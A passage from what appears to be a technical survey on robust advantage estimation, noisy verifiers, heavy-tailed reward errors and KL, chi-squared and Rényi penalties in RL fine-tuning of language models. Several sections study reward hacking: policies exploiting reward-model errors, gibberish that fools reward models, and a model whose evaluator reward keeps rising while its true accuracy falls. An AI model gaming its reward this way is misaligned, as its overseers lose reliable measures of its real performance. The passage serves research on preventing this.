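The faulty answer still has by far the largest advantage in the last row, so the model learns to repeat whatever earned it the faulty 10. The remedy only protects what the model learns from the other seven answers.

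### Testing the bounded advantage

Li and colleagues call their full method RoVR-GSPO. Its center is more elaborate than a median:

1. Divide the rewards into blocks.
2. Find the center of each block with a smooth version of the Huber estimate.
3. Take the median of the block centers.
4. Adjust it slightly according to how many block centers lie below each of several thresholds.

With many blocks and clean data, the last step reduces the variance due to combining the blocks from 1.57 to 1.07 times the minimum. The second step helps when bad values are scattered. In a simulation with 128 numbers in eight blocks, Li and colleagues shifted 16 numbers by 8. When they spread the bad values across all the blocks, ordinary median of means had a typical error of about 1.0, no better than the mean, while their estimator had an error of 0.27. When the bad values filled a single block, median of means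 and their estimator both had an error of 0.12.

The guarantee holds with up to $q$ entirely bad blocks and up to $s$ bad rewards in each of the others. It requires at least $2q+1$ blocks of at least $2s+1$ rewards, so protecting against both bad blocks and bad rewards within the other blocks takes at least nine answers, in three blocks of three. A group of eight, a common choice, can be protected against only one of the two.

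To measure the effect of extreme rewards, Li and colleagues took 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers, scored by a small reward model. They changed one reward at a time by up to 16 standard deviations of all the saved rewards, and measured how much of the original contrast between the other answers' advantages remained. At the largest change, ordinary GRPO kept 3.6% of it. Replacing only the mean with a different center kept 3.5%, even though the new center moved by just 0.06 standard deviations and the mean moved by 1. Also limiting the rewards' distances from the center kept 52%. These changes were very large for a single group, since rewards within a group typically varied only a seventh as much as rewards overall. With a change of 4 standard deviations, ordinary GRPO kept 14.5% and the version with limited distances kept 53%.

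The training results are less decisive. Li and colleagues compared their method with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weights each answer as a whole rather than word by word. With the same reward model, the full method raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on five math benchmarks by 4.0 points. Bounded advantages alone raised it by 1.0 point, mostly from AIME 2025, a 30-question contest where the model got one more question right. The other 3.0 points depended on a change to the answer weights. The full method also gained 2.1 points with a rule-based checker, whose rewards have a fixed range, so they can't include extreme values. Resistance to extreme rewards therefore can't explain all of the improvement.

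### Medians for very small groups

Generating answers takes a lot of compute, and developers with few GPUs may be able to sample only two or four per prompt. The group mean then depends heavily on which answers the model happened to produce, so the same answer can be above the mean in one group, giving it a positive advantage, and below the mean in another, giving it a negative one. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, tested how much such sign errors matter by reversing the sign of some advantages during training. Reversing 5% of them lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

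MC-GRPO replaces the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation. In a group of two answers, the median equals the mean, so the method samples one extra answer to make the group size odd. The median answer then has an advantage of zero, and dropping it leaves $G$ answers to train on. The table shows accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (Math-500), first with GRPO and then with MC-GRPO.

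| Model and task | $G=2$ | $G=4$ | $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9 → 83.5 | 81.3 → 84.0 | 84.5 → 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6 → 77.9 | 77.3 → 79.7 | 79.0 → 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Math-500 | 65.0 → 68.6 | 67.8 → 70.2 | 70.0 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, Math-500 | 78.8 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 82.8 | 80.2 → 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-500 | 72.2 → 76.8 | 74.4 → 76.6 | 75.8 → 77.0 |

Each Math-500 score has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the individual gains are uncertain, but all 15 comparisons show either a gain or a tie. The gains are usually largest for the smallest groups, as expected if a noisy mean is the problem.

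The extra answer does not seem to explain the improvement. On GSM8K with $G=4$, Kim also gave GRPO a fifth answer and dropped the one with the smallest advantage. GRPO then reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for MC-GRPO. Kim cautions that these math rewards are close to binary, and that the benefit may not carry over to learned reward models or human preferences.

### When the outlier is the only correct answer

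Robust methods could also suppress learning. Suppose a checker gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and only one answer in a group of eight is correct. GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, exactly the values that the advantages approach as an error in one reward grows without limit. A method that dampens this pattern to guard against broken rewards could therefore also dampen the signal from a model solving a hard problem for the first time.

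The objection is right about trimming and Winsorizing. Either one leaves a group of zeros, and the model learns nothing from its one success.

A median center doesn't have this effect. Subtracting a number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled answer $y$ leaves the expected update unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=0.$$

The median of the other answers' rewards doesn't depend on the reward of the answer being scored, so subtracting it still trains the model to maximize its mean reward. This holds only approximately when the median includes the answer's own reward, as in MC-GRPO. In the example, the median is 0, so before any division the correct answer gets +1 and the wrong ones get 0, and the model still learns from the correct answer.

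The median absolute deviation is more troublesome because it is always zero in an odd-sized group with only two possible rewards, where more than half the rewards equal the median. MC-GRPO then divides by a small constant meant only to prevent division by zero. If this constant is 0.0001, the lone correct answer gets an advantage of 10,000, so the division amplifies the outlier instead of suppressing it. Kim's accuracy reward for Math-500 has just two values, although an added reward for correct formatting can break ties. Kim also tried the median in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, and gained 3.2 to 6.2 points at $G=2$. The median center is therefore probably responsible for most of the benefit, and a developer with a two-valued reward can leave out the division.

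Limiting the distances is harmless when there are only two rewards, because dividing by the spread undoes the limit. The correct answer in the example gets +2.83. The limit can do harm when rewards are graded. Suppose six answers earn 0, one earns 5 and one earns 10, and all the rewards are correct. GRPO gives the two good answers +0.90 and +2.33. With $\kappa=1$, the bounded version gives them +1.99 and +2.01, so the model no longer learns that one is twice as good as the other. Li and colleagues advise setting $\kappa$ above the range of the rewards when that range is known. With a learned reward model the range is often unknown, so the developer has to decide how large a genuine reward could be.

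Ordinary GRPO already learns too little from rare successes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an analysis showing that GRPO underestimates the advantage of correct answers to hard prompts. If a model answers a prompt correctly one time in eight, 34% of its groups of eight answers contain no correct answer and provide no learning signal. In the other groups, the average share of correct answers is 19% rather than 12.5%, so a correct answer looks less exceptional than it is.

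When a checker accepts only one answer in a group, the chance that the answer is correct depends on how hard the prompt is. One math reward model was found to accept 2% of wrong answers and reject 39% of right ones. At those rates, 81% of accepted answers are correct if the policy solves the problem one time in eight, but only 23% are if it solves the problem one time in a hundred. The group's rewards look the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them can show whether the accepted answer is correct. To estimate that, the developer needs to know how often the checker is wrong.

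### Checkers that accept wrong answers or reject right ones

For math and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that compares the answer with a reference or runs tests on the code. Like wrong preference labels, the checker's mistakes never look extreme. Programs that compare math answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones, for example when the reference is "1/2" and the model wrote "0.5". Gupta and Joshi report that one such program rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

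Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the expected reward is $\rho^+$ for a wrong answer and $1-\rho^-$ for a correct one. Subtracting the group mean removes what the two have in common and leaves a difference of

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

For the language-model checker, $J$ is 0.50, so the useful signal is half as strong as it would be without errors. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), checker errors mostly slow training when $J$ is positive, but when $J$ is zero or below, training stalls or makes the policy worse however long it continues. Checkers with the same $J$ can still produce different results. In one code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, two checkers had a $J$ of 0.3, but the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were wrongful rejections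 and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that $J$ also fails to predict what happens when errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn to exploit.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, correct for random errors in much the same way as the corrected loss for preference labels. They hold out 20% of the training questions, alter half of the answers to make them wrong, and use these to estimate the two error rates. Then they replace each reward $\tilde r$ with

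$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J},$$

whose expected value is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This alone does nothing in GRPO, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any such rescaling. They therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be under a perfect checker, by subtracting the variance that the checker's errors add.

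They tested the method on GSM8K with two small models. Reward models served as checkers, with any positive score counted as acceptance. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2% under the reward model that rejected 39% of correct answers. The other three combinations of model and checker gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. On programming problems, where the checker accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

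These gains probably don't come from removing errors. In Dr. GRPO, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$. The optimizer that El Mansouri and colleagues used largely cancels changes in gradient scale, so the main effect is to weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. For the checker in the 59.2% result, $J$ is 0.59, and lowering the penalty's strength $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.0059 should have almost the same effect without any estimate of error rates.

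In GRPO, the full correction raised accuracy from 76.5% to 79.1% with one checker and from 72.4% to 75.2% with the other. However, correcting only the rewards, which should change nothing, lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8% with the first checker. This drop of almost 4 points is larger than either gain from the full correction, so those gains are not established.

The correction also assumes that errors are random, but a wrong reference answer causes systematic errors. The checker rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts a particular wrong one. $J$ is then negative for that question, and multiplying by a positive constant cannot change its sign. A robust center does not help either, because the checker compares every answer in the group with the same wrong reference.

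Earlier studies had reported that models learn well even from data with only wrong reference answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using the model's own mistakes as references. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of those supposedly wrong references were correct. After they removed these, training on the rest gave an accuracy 9 points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data. They also tried five modified algorithms with half the references wrong, including a correction that used the true error rates. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO with clean data.

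Repairing the data worked better. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models. When a checker is too strict, a small language model can recheck only the answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi found that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. They don't report how often this second check accepts wrong answers, which a developer would most want to know.

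### Clipping as an informal robust estimator

Developers were limiting the influence of extreme training signals long before they used robust advantages. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit $c$ to length $c$ and keeps its direction, much as the Huber estimate limits deviations. PPO and GRPO also clip the likelihood ratio $w$, which is the probability of an action (for a language model, usually the next word) under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. The quantity they maximize is

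$$\min\{wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\}.$$

Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021) asked in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* whether clipping works because it handles heavy tails. They trained PPO on eight simulated robot tasks and measured the kurtosis of the gradient lengths, which is high when extreme values are common. The gradients became more heavy-tailed as training went on. When the data came from the current policy, the heavy tails came from outliers in the advantages, mostly negative advantages. As the policy moved away from the one that had produced the data, the likelihood ratios became heavy-tailed too.

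A small change in the policy can give the ratio of current to old policy probabilities heavy tails. If both policies are normal distributions with the same mean, and the current one has a larger standard deviation ($\sigma_1$) than the old one ($\sigma_2$), the ratio has a finite moment of order $k$ only if $k<\sigma_1^2/(\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2)$. Its variance is infinite once $\sigma_1$ is about 41% larger than $\sigma_2$.

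Garg and colleagues then replaced PPO's three clipping rules with a geometric median of block-averaged gradients, and the new version performed nearly as well as standard PPO. This suggests that clipping acts like a robust estimator, at least in robot control. The experiment doesn't show that the same holds for language models, whose rewards and policies are quite different.

The ratio clip does not limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, which is where Garg and colleagues found the outliers. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 5 contribute 2.4 to the objective, since the clip lowers the ratio to 1.2. With an advantage of −2 and the same ratio, the contribution is −10, because the objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products.

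RoVR-GSPO also addresses the ratios. GSPO weights each answer by averaging the logarithms of its word-level ratios, so a few odd words can shift the weight of a whole answer. Li and colleagues replace that average with a robust one. In saved training data, this reduced the shift in the log-weight by 26% for a single extreme word and by 87% for a burst covering a fifth of the answer. It had less effect on whether answers were clipped. The share of answers whose clipping status changed fell from 22.5% to 19.4% for upward single-word errors and stayed at about 48% for upward bursts. The robust average is also no longer a true likelihood ratio, so the method corrects less accurately for old data.

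*Tracking the Median of Gradients with a Stochastic Proximal Point Method* (2024) connects clipping to robust statistics by showing that several clipping methods are special cases of an algorithm that estimates the median gradient over successive training steps. It also shows that training on median gradients converges even when the gradients have infinite variance. But if only one batch in a hundred contains a success on a hard problem, the median gradient may barely reflect that success.

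Developers usually clip the gradient after averaging it over a batch. This limits how far one bad batch can move the model, but it doesn't limit how much one bad answer contributes to the average. If clipping shortens a batch gradient from length 10 to length 1, its direction is unchanged, so a faulty answer that dominated the average still determines which way the model moves.

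## Training against a reward whose errors may have heavy tails

Gradient clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy, but many small steps in the same direction can still move it far. Developers rely mainly on the KL penalty to limit the total change, hoping that the reward model's errors stay small while the policy stays close to the starting model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this approach can fail completely when the errors have heavy tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a good measure tends to stop being one when people optimize it.

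Kwa and colleagues write the reward model's score, the proxy reward, as $U=V+X$. Here $V$ is the true utility, which the developer cares about but cannot observe, and $X$ is the error.

### A large reward for almost no KL

Suppose that an answer from the starting model has a proxy reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for any $t$ above 1. The average reward is 2. About one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000, and those answers average 20,000. Now change the policy so that it gives such an answer with probability 0.0005, and leave everything else in proportion. This adds about $0.0005\times 20{,}000=10$ to the average reward. With $p=0.0005$ and $q=10^{-8}$, the cost is

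$$\mathrm{KL}=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\approx 0.005\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Moving the mean of a normal distribution by $s$ standard deviations costs $s^2/2$ nats, so the same 0.005 nats would move it by only 0.1 standard deviations.

Rarer answers require even less KL divergence. A policy can also add 10 to its average reward by giving answers that score above one million with probability 0.000005, which takes only 0.00007 nats. In general, raising the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$ adds at least about $c$ to the average and requires a divergence of at most about $\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)}$. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the required divergence falls to zero as $t$ increases. It does not vanish with an exponential tail, because the logarithm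 then grows in proportion to $t$. Adding 10 to the mean of an exponential distribution with mean 1 takes at least 7.6 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, and for any chosen levels of reward and KL divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a lower KL divergence than those levels. Increasing the penalty $\beta$ therefore doesn't help. In the example, even with $\beta=1{,}000$, the penalty is about 5 and the policy has a net gain of 5.

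Almost none of this gain has to come from utility. If $V$ has light tails, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can barely change the average of $V$. In the example, a normally distributed utility could rise by at most 0.1 standard deviations, while the proxy reward rises by 10. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the case where the proxy reward grows without limit but the policy is no more useful than the starting model.

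The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A million answers sampled from the starting model have about a 1% chance of including one that scores above 10,000, although training might reach such scores gradually through less extreme rewards. With a fixed $\beta$, Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, so utility could also rise. They are more worried about adjusting $\beta$ to hold the KL divergence at a target. A policy that has reached the target can still raise its proxy reward by making its errors more extreme, and offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its other answers fall.

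### What light tails guarantee

The companion theorem is reassuring because it shows that the utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that $V$ and $X$ are independent, both have light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are normally distributed, for example, this raises the mean of $V$ by $\sigma_V^2/\beta$ and the mean of $X$ by $\sigma_X^2/\beta$. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is a gain in utility, however hard the developer optimizes.

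Independence is essential here. Suppose utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero for most unusually good or bad answers, but for answers with a utility between −1 and 1 it is normal with standard deviation 2. It has light tails and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet about one answer in 800 is a mediocre one that reaches a proxy reward of 6 through a lucky error, while only one in a billion is good enough to get there without one. As the threshold rises, the average utility of the answers above it approaches 1 and goes no higher. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as 0, but within the mediocre range the better answers need less luck.)

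Real reward models show a similar pattern. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), reward models scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for an equal number of wrong answers. Above a score of 4, wrong answers outnumber correct ones by nearly three to one, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

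This kind of dependence probably explains why researchers have seen utility fall during training on reward models whose scores look light-tailed. Dependence alone isn't always harmful, though. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied utility and error that are jointly normal with covariance $c$. The average utility of answers with a proxy reward above a high threshold $m$ is then about

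$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+c}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between utility and proxy reward. If the two are positively correlated at the start, raising the proxy reward keeps raising utility.

Heavy-tailed errors that favor bad answers are the worst case. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, utility has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the largest errors occur mostly on answers with low utility. If the chance of an error above $t$ is again $1/t^2$, answers with a proxy reward above 100 have an average utility of about 0.0001. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimization does harm. Catastrophic Goodhart, despite its name, is the weak form, in which over-optimization is useless but not harmful.

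### Measuring the tail of a reward model

The simplest test for a heavy tail is a quantile plot, which plots the sorted rewards against the values a reference distribution would produce for a sample of that size. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. With an exponential reference, the points curve upward at the high end if the upper tail is heavy and downward if it is normal.

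The Hill estimator gives a number instead. With the rewards sorted from largest to smallest as $x_{(1)},x_{(2)},\dots$, it averages how far the $k$ largest lie above the next one on a logarithmic scale:

$$H_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}.$$

If the chance of exceeding $t$ falls like $t^{-a}$, $H_k$ is close to $1/a$, which is 0.5 in the running example. Researchers plot $H_k$ against $k$ and look for a level stretch, which suggests a heavy tail.

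Reward models pose a problem for the Hill estimator because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the preferences unchanged but changes $H_k$. For example, a reward of 12 against a threshold of 10 contributes 0.18, but adding 100 to both reduces the contribution to 0.018.

Kwa and colleagues applied both methods to two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's rewards looked approximately normal. Starling's were ambiguous. Their Hill estimate was near 0.20 for the highest values, which would correspond to a tail of $1/t^5$. On 16,000 answers generated by Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic starting model, Starling's rewards also looked approximately normal, and the Hill estimate never leveled off.

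The best token sequence found in a direct search for high Starling scores was so improbable under Llama that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026) found a similar result more recently in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They used a Skywork-Reward-V2 model to score 5,000 completions of each of several partial answers to math problems. The bulk of the rewards was often skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve.

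### Why light-tailed rewards do not settle the question

Both teams measured the proxy reward $U$, but the theorems for light tails concern the error $X$. If the utility $V$ and the error $X$ both had heavy tails that canceled out, $U$ could still look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. To measure the error, researchers would need reliable utility scores for the same answers, particularly the most extreme ones.

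A more practical difficulty is that a sample of n answers reveals little about events rarer than one in n. Suppose rewards are normal except for one answer in a million, which scores 1,000 standard deviations above the mean. A sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of containing such an answer. A policy that gives it 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10 standard deviations, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original policy. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that a top-ranked reward model can score meaningless text far above good answers. Light tails on ordinary samples therefore do not bound the reward model's error.

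Small samples can also suggest heavy tails where there are none. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested this on toxicity scores, which raise the same statistical problem as rewards. Zhou estimated a shape parameter that is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential or normal ones, and negative for distributions with an upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, which used only the top 100 scores for each estimate, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the parameter from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes about 1,570 tail scores per condition, or 31,400 prompts if the tail is defined as the top 5%.

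Even the large samples gave misleading estimates at first. The estimates for four language models were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the scores were probabilities and could not exceed 1. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, the estimates at a higher threshold fell to between −0.18 and 0. A developer should therefore measure the tail on the scale that training uses, because converting the scores to another scale can change how heavy the tail is.

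### Bounding the reward

The simplest remedy is to clip each reward to a fixed range or pass it through a bounded function. If rewards lie in a range of width $R$, a policy with a KL divergence of $D$ can raise the average reward by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$. Clipping the rewards in the running example at 10 leaves a range of 9, so a divergence of 0.005 nats can raise the average by at most 0.45, compared with 10 before clipping.

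The bound has to apply to the reward for each answer. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the average reward instead makes matters worse. Because the policy gains nothing from reward beyond that limit, it does best by reaching the limit with almost no KL divergence, which rare extreme errors make possible.

Clipping is harmless if values beyond the limit are mostly errors, but dangerous if they are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that, if its losses were clipped, would have no reason to prefer a moderately large loss to a huge one. For the model described earlier, which causes 100 units of harm in 1% of conversations, clipping each harm at 5 units would lower the measured average from 1 unit to 0.05. Clipping also can't correct a light-tailed error that favors bad answers.

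### Penalizing large changes in probability

A developer can instead keep the rewards and change the penalty. Let $w$ be an answer's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the policy's average of $\log w$, and the chi-squared divergence is its average of $w-1$. In the running example, the policy gives extreme answers with probability 0.0005, which is 50,000 times their probability under the starting model. Since the logarithm of 50,000 is about 11, the KL divergence is only about 0.005, but the chi-squared divergence is about $0.0005\times 50{,}000=25$. Switching to answers with rewards above one million does not lower the chi-squared divergence.

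The chi-squared divergence also bounds the gain. If the starting model's rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, their average can change by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. This bound requires a finite variance, which a reward with a $1/t^2$ tail doesn't have. A policy could in principle still gain without limit by combining answers from many parts of that tail, though far less easily than under a KL penalty.

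Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turned this into a guarantee about true utility that doesn't require independence. Suppose the proxy reward and utility have correlation $\rho$ on the starting model's answers. The standardized proxy is then $\rho$ times the standardized utility plus a remainder with variance $1-\rho^2$. The policy can raise the remainder's average by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$, and the rest of the gain must come from utility:

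$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If proxy reward and utility have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.8, a gain of one standard deviation in proxy reward with a chi-squared divergence of 1 means that utility must rise by at least half a standard deviation. If the same gain comes with a divergence of 4, the lower bound on the change in utility is −0.25 standard deviations, so improvement is not guaranteed. The developer must also know $\rho$, which requires measuring utility on at least some answers.

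Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model, the proxy, and used a larger reward model to measure utility. The starting policy's median utility score was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so any advantage of the chi-squared penalty is slight.

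The choice of what the penalty compares can matter more than the choice of divergence. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, penalizing changes in the policy's actions did not improve on the starting policy with either divergence. Penalizing changes in both the situations the policy reached and its actions reduced the loss by about a third with either divergence. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer.

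Rényi divergences extend the same idea. The divergence of order $\alpha$ is

$$D_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[w^{\alpha-1}\big].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at $\alpha=2$. Higher orders penalize large values of $w$ more strongly and allow heavier tails in the reward. The reward needs a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$, which is 1.5 for $\alpha=3$, and the reward in the running example meets this condition.

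*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how the best policy changes when a limit on the order-2 divergence replaces the KL penalty. Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Under the order-2 limit, it grows in proportion to how far the reward exceeds a cutoff, and answers below the cutoff get zero probability. If one answer's reward exceeds the cutoff by 1,000 and another's by 10, the first gets 100 times the boost of the second under the order-2 limit, compared with $e^{990/\beta}$ times under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$.

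Their theorem covers rewards whose chance of deviating from the average by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$ for some scale $K$. Tails with $\theta$ below 1 are heavy, but power laws such as $1/t^2$ are heavier still, and the theorem excludes them. For a policy with Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ from the starting model, the gain in average reward is at most

$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\,[D_\alpha+C_{\alpha,\theta}]^{1/\theta}+2\Big),$$

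where $C$ measures the spread of the rewards. The gain is therefore finite for any fixed divergence, which KL cannot guarantee. But the bound is very loose. With $\theta=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$, it allows a gain of about $335C$ even for a policy that hasn't changed at all. It also limits only the proxy reward and doesn't ensure that utility rises.

### Testing Rényi penalties

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the penalties on Qwen2.5-1.5B. A small reward model trained on HH supplied the rewards, and a stronger reward model stood in for utility. Since ordinary rewards look light-tailed, they made them heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping the signs. At the 8th power, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004. With the KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose at first and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. With Rényi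 penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score typically rose and leveled off.

The comparison probably favors the Rényi penalties, because all runs used $\beta=1$. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence of the same policy and can be much larger. In the running example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 3.3 and the KL divergence is 0.005. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a stronger penalty, and a KL penalty with a larger $\beta$ might have matched it. The runs also may not reproduce the mechanism in the theorem, because standard GRPO with four answers per prompt caps every advantage at about 1.7, however extreme the reward.

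In another experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues deliberately provoked extreme rewards from a reward model by training a policy to exploit its weaknesses. Under the KL penalty, the exploited model's reward kept rising while a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the two rose together and the separate score leveled off. Neither experiment shows that heavy tails occur in ordinary training, and neither had people judge the answers.

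### Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, which can help if the models make different mistakes. Suppose an answer deserves a score of 1, and five reward models give it 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 50. The mean is 10.8, the median is 1.0 and the minimum is 0.8. Taking the minimum guards only against scores that are too high, since a single model that wrongly returns −50 would determine the result.

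If the models' errors are independent, the choice between mean, median and minimum makes a large difference to the tail. Suppose each of five models has an error that exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. For high $t$, their mean exceeds $t$ with probability about $1/(5t^2)$, so averaging makes extreme errors five times rarer but leaves the tail just as heavy. The median exceeds $t$ only if at least three of the errors do, which has probability about $10/t^6$. The minimum exceeds $t$ only if all five do, which has probability $1/t^{10}$.

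These are still power laws, so catastrophic Goodhart remains possible in theory. A policy could add 10 to its average reward by using median errors above 10,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.04 nats. KL depends on an answer's rarity only through its logarithm, so the improvement barely changes it. Training that learns from sampled answers benefits much more, because an error that large would occur once in $10^{23}$ answers.

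None of the three rules removes an error that all the reward models share. If all five overrate a long answer by 3 points, the mean, the median and the minimum are each 3 points too high. Early experiments in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) showed that ensembles reduced over-optimization but did not eliminate it, because all the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the fine-tuning differed.

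Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging helps. If $J$ models have errors with equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth just under 2, and no number is worth more than 2. With independent and unbiased models, adding more continues to help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the shortfall in utility then shrinks like $1/\sqrt{J}$, so halving it takes four times as many models.

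Disagreement between the models' scores is a poor warning sign of error. With five models whose errors have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, the expected variance among their scores for an answer is only 0.08, while the error of their mean has a variance of 0.92. With uncorrelated errors, the figures are 0.8 and 0.2. The scores are therefore closest together when averaging helps least. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If an answer's true quality were 3 points lower and every model's error 3 points higher, every score would be unchanged.

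Later training experiments fit this account. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on grade-school math problems with rewards from several evaluators. The reward curve was smoother than with a single evaluator, but the model's true accuracy improved at first and then fell while its reward kept rising. The model had apparently found answers that all the evaluators wrongly rewarded.

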